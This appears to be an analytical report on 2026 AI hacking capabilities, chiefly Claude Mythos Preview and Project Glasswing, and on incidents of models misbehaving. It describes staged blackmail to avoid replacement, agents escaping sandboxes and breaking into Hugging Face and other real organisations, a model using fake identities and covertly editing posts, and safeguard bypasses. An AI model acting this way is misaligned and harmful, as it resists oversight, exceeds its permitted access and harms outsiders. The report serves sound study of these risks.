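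The evidence is nonetheless strong enough to conclude that AI-assisted hacking is real. Google and Volexity, a security firm that doesn't make AI models, have both found it in their own investigations. They and Anthropic mostly describe familiar kinds of crime and espionage, done faster and with fewer people. The harm is serious but not catastrophic. The claim that AI did 80 to 90% of the work in one campaign is credible, but it still depends on Anthropic's own account.

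These records are a poor guide to newer systems because they arrive late. Verizon's data ended in October 2025, seven months before the report came out. Anthropic's September cases all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found no malicious hacking with its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. Criminals seem to want the more powerful models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days as part of an effort to reach an unreleased Claude model. The group never gained access, but it had no financial reason to exaggerate what the model could do.

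## Claude Mythos Preview (2026): a model restricted for its hacking ability

The hackers in Anthropic's September 2026 cases used Claude models that anyone could buy. Anthropic had announced another model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, but did not plan to sell it to the public, largely because of how well it could break into software. Unlike OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, Anthropic's warning was mainly about abilities it said the model already had, so outsiders with access could test them.

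Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company said AI models could now beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It expected such abilities to spread soon and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

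Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got access, and Anthropic added about 150 more on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

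According to the announcement, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Outsiders could check very little else at first. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, that more than 99% of the flaws still had no patch, so describing them would have helped attackers. For some of these flaws they published a hash, a short code calculated from a document, which changes if anyone alters the text. Once Anthropic publishes the full report on a flaw, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the report existed in April, though this doesn't show that the flaw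 is real or serious.

### The critics, and what everyone was selling

On the Core Memory podcast, Sam Altman of OpenAI accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the announcement marketing hype, and Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, called it "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" after seeing what the model found in his code. Gary Marcus and other commentators cited an experiment in which small, cheap models recognised some of the flaws Mythos had found. The programmer Simon Willison, however, judged the restriction necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

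Many of the people and companies in this argument have a commercial interest in it. A month after the Mythos announcement, Altman's company started a similar restricted-access programme for its models. Schneier advises AISLE, the startup that ran the small-model experiment and sells a rival AI bug-finder. VulnCheck, which has published the most detailed criticism of Glasswing, sells data on which flaws attackers exploit, so it benefits if customers decide most other flaws can wait. Anthropic charges for Mythos Preview once the free credits run out. Its launch partners include security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which may sell more when customers are worried.

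Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, which makes its stated concern more credible. It is hard to say how much it lost overall, because it got a great deal of attention and could still charge its partners. When it released a public version in June, it limited use on subscription plans because it might not have enough computing capacity, so a small launch in April may have suited it anyway.

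Whatever its motive, Anthropic made four claims that each need separate evidence. It said that Mythos Preview finds serious flaws, builds working exploits, and is far ahead of other models, and that releasing it widely would cause great damage.

### Finding flaws

The best evidence that Mythos Preview finds real flaws comes from Mozilla, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser that it found while testing the model. According to the 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), that was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found two Firefox versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best previous model.

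Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. By 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6% of the flaws they checked were real, but that only 62.4% were high or critical.

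This result was less favorable than the one Anthropic had published in April, when Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The samples differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but in the larger check reviewers lowered the severity rating of nearly a third of the flaws that turned out to be real. Anthropic published the less favorable result too, which a company interested only in hype would have had reason to leave out.

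The startup AISLE tested whether a special model was needed. It gave eight other models the piece of code that contained a flaw, along with background and hints about the kind of mistake to look for. All eight identified a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully identified the OpenBSD flaw, and another partly identified it.

Recognising a mistake in a passage that somebody has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole program. AISLE answers that ordinary software can pick out the passages. In a follow-up, it narrowed the search automatically and found the FreeBSD flaw again with cheap models, but it did not claim to have done the same for OpenBSD. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026), a critical brief for company boards, describes a test in which two models that anyone can download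 produced eight findings in two minutes for $0.75. Two of the findings matched flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested several models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without hints. It gave them the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and told them to find vulnerabilities, roughly the same instruction Anthropic had given Mythos Preview. None of the models correctly identified either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

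Semgrep's result is good evidence that earlier models usually couldn't find these flaws unaided, but it doesn't prove that they never could. Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw in a search of about a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A weaker model might also succeed given enough attempts.

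The model was much less impressive on curl. Only one of its five reports described a vulnerability, and that one was low-severity. Stenberg wrote that he saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools his project had used before.

Defenders of Mythos Preview replied that curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world and has few weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. That doesn't fully explain the result, because AISLE then scanned the repaired code and found six more vulnerabilities, which received entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. The rival tool clearly did better on this program. But AISLE had been scanning curl since mid-2025 and described one of the six as the oldest issue ever reported there, so its earlier scans had presumably also missed that one.

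The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. Its report, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), concluded that Mythos Preview may be as good at finding flaws as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models were already very good at it. The main improvements were probably fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity, which save the people who check its work a lot of time.

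Epoch AI also cautioned that discoveries surged at the same time as spending. Anthropic was giving its partners free use of the model, and OpenAI was funding its own programme. An organisation that searches much harder will find more flaws even with the same tool. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities.

### Building exploits

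The evidence for the model's skill at building exploits is stronger. A flaw does no harm until someone works out how to use it, which has usually taken more expertise than most attackers have. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it.

Carlini and colleagues tested this with flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs in web pages. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The exploits worked against the engine but not the complete browser, which has other defences, and Mozilla had already patched the flaws. Still, this was a large improvement over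 a model that was only a few months old.

The model also seems to lower the skill an attacker needs. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it in the evening to find a way to take over a program, and had a working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote from the company, not a controlled trial like the ones in biology, so it doesn't show how often a novice would succeed.

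Academic researchers have since built harder tests, with some support from Anthropic. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model descriptions of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing, the test's most serious level, on 16 to 18 of them. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, did so on one or two.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no AI model to sell, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview using "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could do before April 2025.

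AISI also built two simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. The first imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish the second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site.

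AISI later received a newer version of the model and reported on it in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The table shows how many attempts ended in a complete takeover.

| Model | Company network | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

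With only ten attempts, a difference between three successes and six could easily arise by chance. The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones, because no defenders responded to the attack, the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, and AISI had given it initial access. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

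The small-model experiment doesn't count against any of this, because AISLE asked the models to reason about how an exploit might work, not to build one. AISLE also acknowledged that building one might take a model like Mythos Preview.

### How far ahead it was

Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of hacking skill, most of which measure exploit-building, into a single index and compared each new model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If progress had continued at its earlier pace, a model this good would have appeared around November 2026, with a 90% interval of July 2026 to May 2027.

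Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval from 1 to 5 months, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was probably a few months rather than 7, and may have been smaller.

Some people had compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 and concluded that they were about equal. Epoch AI found that these people had often mixed up two versions of Mythos Preview. Several early tests, including AISI's first, used a version from before the April release that was close to GPT-5.5. The Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. Some of the tests were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

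GPT-5.5 also cost much less to run. The security company XBOW called Mythos Preview a major advance in finding flaws in source code but thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most work.

So Anthropic was right that its model was ahead at building exploits, but other companies were making fast progress too. Before either model appeared, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models beat that trend. By the end of June, the US government was worried enough about OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, to ask the company to give it only to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

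### The public release in June

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing models like Mythos Preview and potentially causing severe harm. Eighteen days later it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). It also gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the safeguards against hacking.

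Fable 5 relies on classifiers that detect requests about hacking and certain other subjects and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that Fable 5 made no progress on its hacking tests with these safeguards on, though nobody tried to bypass the safeguards in those tests. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to bypass them without finding a universal method. AISI made some progress towards one in brief testing.

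Anthropic may have nearly finished the safeguards when it issued the May warning, so the short interval before the release doesn't prove that the warning was for show. In the same update, it had promised to release such a model "in the near future", and it wrote in June that it had been improving the safeguards for months. The release also doesn't contradict the claim that Mythos Preview was dangerous, since Anthropic was still restricting the hacking ability, but it does show that withholding the model from everyone was temporary. Since October, qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access.

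Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone, which it did that evening. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used its powers over exports that affect national security.

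The order put Anthropic in an awkward position, because it had spent two months explaining how dangerous these models could be and now had to argue that the government was overreacting. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given no details in writing but seemed worried about a way round the safeguards. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, this technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. This argument is consistent with the April warning, because Anthropic did not restrict Mythos Preview for its ability to find simple flaws.

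Anthropic later wrote that the technique came from an Amazon report and had allowed only routine defensive work. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

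As far as anyone has disclosed, officials issued the order because of one outside report of a limited problem, so it is better evidence of how worried they were than of what the model could do. It would be strong evidence of danger if they had acted on their own tests showing serious harm. But the order did cost Anthropic more than two weeks of sales of its best product, so a company that exaggerates danger for profit risks losing sales if a government believes it.

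### The count after seven months

VulnCheck published its harshest assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), in November. Its researcher Patrick Garrity had traced 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws) to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of them. Anthropic's own ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. Garrity wrote that he didn't know how anyone could read the numbers "as anything but damning".

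Garrity had written in May that new AI models seemed to be helping people find and fix vulnerabilities they would otherwise have missed, according to Cyber Daily.

Anthropic's dashboard gives a different picture of the same programme. Anthropic (2026) published these totals on 2 November. They cover Mythos Preview and the company's other models.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws, before anyone checks them | 37,966 |
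| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by them | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is therefore misleading. Most of the 37,966 are unchecked suspicions, and a maintainer can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported. Anthropic's total of 629 patches is also well above the 217 that VulnCheck counted in the ledger, but it is still only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

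VulnCheck also seems to have misread the ledger's duplicates, which rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months. It took the rise to mean that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same as another of Anthropic's own. The rise is still embarrassing for Anthropic, which had been counting many flaws twice and had to lower three of its published totals.

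Others sometimes find the same flaws before Anthropic does, though. In an earlier review of the ledger, VulnCheck found several flaws whose patches seemed to predate Anthropic's reports. It also noted that AISLE had provided a fix for one flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, well before Anthropic reported it. If defenders can find the same flaws independently, attackers may be able to as well.

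VulnCheck's criticism of the findings' quality is more persuasive. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the reviewed findings are real, but that figure includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers don't think are worth fixing. In October Anthropic launched a service that sends reports to maintainers who ask for them and leaves the checking to them. By November curl's maintainers had received 34 reports and assessed 25. They confirmed 6 of those (24%) as low-severity vulnerabilities and rejected the other 19 as not being vulnerabilities.

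Fixes are delayed largely because there are too few people to write them. Many of the maintainers are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. Anthropic hadn't passed on thousands of flaws that the outside firms had confirmed, because it lacked the capacity to report them. Finding flaws faster than people can fix them may not improve security.

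The 442 CVEs also leave out most of the flaws the Glasswing partners found in their own products. Anthropic said the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May, but that figure comes from the companies, and outsiders can't check it.

The public catalogue of flaws disclosed by software makers offers a rough check. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Linux. Before the Mythos announcement, the highest monthly count was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

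The rise has continued and extends well beyond those 21 organisations. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows 17,223 flaws of all severities in November 2026, compared with 3,009 in November 2025. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a revised mid-year forecast of about 66,000 for the whole of 2026, 46% above the original. On Epoch AI's figures, the total passed the revised forecast in September.

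The number of software flaws discovered clearly rose sharply in 2026, and the rise would be hard to explain without AI. But the catalogue doesn't show how much of the rise was due to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's models were also in use, many more people were looking for flaws, and Epoch AI acknowledges that increased interest in bug-hunting may account for part of the rise. The flaws that VulnCheck could trace to Anthropic's own searches make up a very small part of it.

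### Why so few attacks

The low number of attacks is the critics' best argument against the claim that wide release would cause great damage. Attackers have exploited two of the 442 flaws. At the 1.3% rate that VulnCheck found for AI-assisted discoveries in the first half of the year, they would have exploited about six. Some of the flaws are recent and attackers may still exploit them, but there is no sign so far of the wave of attacks that some readers of the April announcement must have expected.

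However, this number doesn't test Anthropic's claim. The company was worried about what attackers could do with Mythos Preview, and it kept the model away from them. The two exploited flaws show how useful Anthropic's discoveries have been to attackers without the model, who usually learned of a flaw only when the software's maker was ready to publish a fix. There would be few attacks if the model was never very dangerous, but also if it was dangerous and the restriction worked.

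Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose three possibilities are equally likely at the start: the threat was weak, the threat was serious and the precaution worked, or the threat was serious and the precaution failed. Suppose the chance of seeing so few attacks is 95% if the threat was weak, 90% if the precaution worked and 20% if it failed. After seeing so few attacks, an observer should put these possibilities at about 46%, 44% and 10%. The quiet months are good evidence that the precaution didn't fail against a serious threat, but they barely help in deciding whether the threat was serious in the first place.

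This problem applies to precautions in general, and it can protect a false warning as easily as a true one. If Anthropic could credit its precautions for every month without harm, nothing would ever count against its warning. It therefore helps to look at what the precautions could have prevented.

Most of the flaws Anthropic reported had no patch by November, so patching can only partly explain why they aren't turning up in real attacks. If the flaws are as serious as the company says and attackers can find them with other tools, some of them should be. Restricting access to Mythos Preview could also explain their absence, but that explanation gets weaker as other models catch up. GPT-5.5 has been public since April without causing a catastrophe. This is only modest evidence against the more alarming forecasts, because GPT-5.5 is much worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits, and attackers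 were exploiting more flaws in 2026 than in 2025.

A fairer test will come when attackers can get a model as capable as Mythos Preview without its safeguards, for example by downloading it. Researchers could then compare attacks on software that Glasswing partners had scanned and repaired with attacks on similar software that nobody had scanned or repaired. If attacks do much more damage to the unrepaired software, Anthropic's warning was justified and the precaution did some good. If attackers have such a model for a year and both kinds of software are still about as safe as before, the warning was wrong.

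## Models that misbehave: staged blackmail tests and real break-ins

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of what people might do with it. The other worry is loss of control, and in 2025 the best-known evidence for it came from a scenario researchers had invented.

### An invented office

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its system card described a simulation in which the model blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Willison called this one of the card's most entertaining details and noted that it drew a lot of media attention. *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's full study, followed in June and covers 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers.

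Each model played Alex, an AI system that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without anyone's approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. The emails showed that management was abandoning that goal and that a new executive, Kyle, would replace Alex later that day with a model that shared management's aims. They also showed that Kyle was having an affair. Nobody told the models to blackmail him. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model.

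The table shows how often ten of the models used blackmail. The last column gives the rates for a second version of the test, in which Alex had no assigned goal and the replacement model had the same aims as Alex.

| Model | Goal conflict and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
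| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

The threat of replacement alone rarely led GPT-4.1 or Sonnet 3.7 to blackmail, but it nearly always led Opus 4 to do so. When Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Adding instructions that included a ban on using personal affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

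In another experiment, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real workplace. It said the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs, and it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of those. It said it was in a test in 64.8% of runs, and it blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. Anthropic suggested that its measurements might therefore understate how often models would misbehave in less artificial settings.

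The gap is large, but it doesn't prove that believing the scene was real caused the blackmail, because Anthropic didn't assign the belief at random. Opus 4 produced both the judgment about whether the scene was real and the decision to blackmail, so something else about a run, such as how closely the model's reasoning followed the plot, may have affected both. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its actions.

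### Building a scene to get a headline

Anthropic acknowledges that it built the scene to produce blackmail. Its researchers kept rewriting the prompts to make two of its models misbehave more often. They implied that employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, so that blackmail looked like the only option left. They also put the important facts next to one another. Anthropic concedes that this may have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a secret simply because the story contains one.

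The 96% rate therefore describes the staged experiment, not the chance that Claude will blackmail an employer. Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such case in real use.

The method can be defended as a kind of crash test, which shows how a car holds up in a collision, not how often drivers crash. The experiment tested whether models would keep to their limits when every acceptable way of reaching their goal had failed, and most of these models didn't. The researchers had tuned the prompts only on Claude models, yet Google's and xAI's models behaved in much the same way, so the result wasn't specific to Claude. This supports the narrow conclusion that the safety training of 2025 didn't reliably prevent such behaviour. The experiment didn't measure how often models face such situations in real work.

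Staged tests can also produce reassuring results. When UK AISI tested whether Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research, neither attempted it spontaneously. AISI couldn't rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised a test.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported a break-in to part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

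OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents taking the test had weaker safeguards than the company's public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But the agents discovered they could leave each other notes in a shared store of software packages, and they exploited flaws in that store to get online. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

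OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

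Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't solve. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents quickly worked out how to generate the hidden texts without breaking into anything. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they got the texts, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in gained them nothing.

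Some agents wrote that their actions were wrong. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and "potentially outside intended scope", then noted that it still needed a solution. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, partly because they tended to help their peers.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk theft in the logs a company has reviewed doesn't prove that nothing left its systems.

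METR and Redwood took no payment. Their three investigators spent a combined six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR and Redwood say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's separate account of the incident.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

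After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident, whose records the first search had missed.

All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside firm. Anthropic says Claude's instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude was running without its usual safeguards against hacking, and nobody had told it which systems were off limits.

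In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abandon its task, then broke into outside systems.

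In July Anthropic described these events as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, its researchers concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise.

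Meta's case came out in August. Citing people familiar with the matter, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in. In a statement to CNN quoted by Willison (2026), a spokesperson blamed the testing firm Irregular for a misconfiguration that let the model reach the internet. Irregular had also set up the tests described in Anthropic's July disclosure, according to NPR (2026). Meta wouldn't give NPR more details of what its model did.

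In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute cite an incident involving Google's models alongside the incidents at OpenAI and Meta.

### The British test and its replay

The UK AI Security Institute had an incident of its own in late July. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute was testing seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had thought this unnecessary for models with safety training.

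In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow.

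Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as simulated people, as Claude had in Anthropic's incidents. AISI then tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known the people were real, and published the results in October. Järviniemi and colleagues give the details.

During a long task, a model's working memory fills up, so the model writes a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, while a second program generated realistic responses so that nothing reached the outside world.

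Telling Mythos 5 the truth about its target did not make it attack less often. With about four additions, it usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it attacked at the same rate. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", attacks fell to 3 of 25 runs.

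Anthropic got a slightly more reassuring result when it reran the malicious-package incident. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made little difference here either, but Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was unambiguous.

Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding tools, but human programmers who use those tools keep such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Other models did this too, but less often.

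The replay was itself a simulation, so a model that noticed would have been right to think nobody could be hurt. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra for this reason, but they don't think the problem seriously affected their findings about Mythos 5. If they are right, what a model writes about whether its situation is real can be a poor guide to what it will do. This is another reason not to read too much into the gap between 55.1% and 6.5% in the blackmail experiment.

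### How much models differ

AISI next tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Attempted an attack on an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
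| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 reflects better behaviour, because the newer Claude models' output was also much more likely to raise the possibility of a test. That happened in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. GPT-6 Astra's output stated in 89% of runs that the responses the model was getting were fake, so its score is also hard to interpret.

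The models also gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5 and the newer Claude models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, which makes GPT-5.5's score of zero less reassuring.

How often a model misbehaves also depends heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's own imitation of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did about 30% of the time.

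Anthropic built a separate test for the biased reasoning it had found in the incidents. Its production models have generally shown less of this reasoning over time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates. The company couldn't find a single root cause, but more alignment training reduced the problem.

That suggests developers can make their models behave better if they work at it. Even models from the same company differ so much that one model's bad result is weak evidence about AI in general. As with AISI's test, though, a low score may partly reflect a model's skill at recognising tests.

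### Careless testing, bad behaviour or publicity

Better isolation would have prevented most of the harm, as Anthropic says of its own incidents. Willison found the attacks in UK AISI's test "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had left the internet on and turned the filters off. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the Hugging Face breach was more about failed containment than a new kind of attacker.

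OpenAI had the clearest warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, as the company later acknowledged. The leaders who handled an outage in early July didn't know about the board or grasp what it meant, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Axios covered the warning in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

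Carelessness explains how the models could reach strangers' computers, but not why they attacked them. It also fits OpenAI's case less well than Meta's or Anthropic's, because OpenAI had tried to contain its agents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from OpenAI's case, in which an agent got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

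AISI's figures are the best evidence that the models were part of the problem. All seven models had internet access, but Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs weren't identical, and in some a faulty prompt implied there was no permitted solution. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

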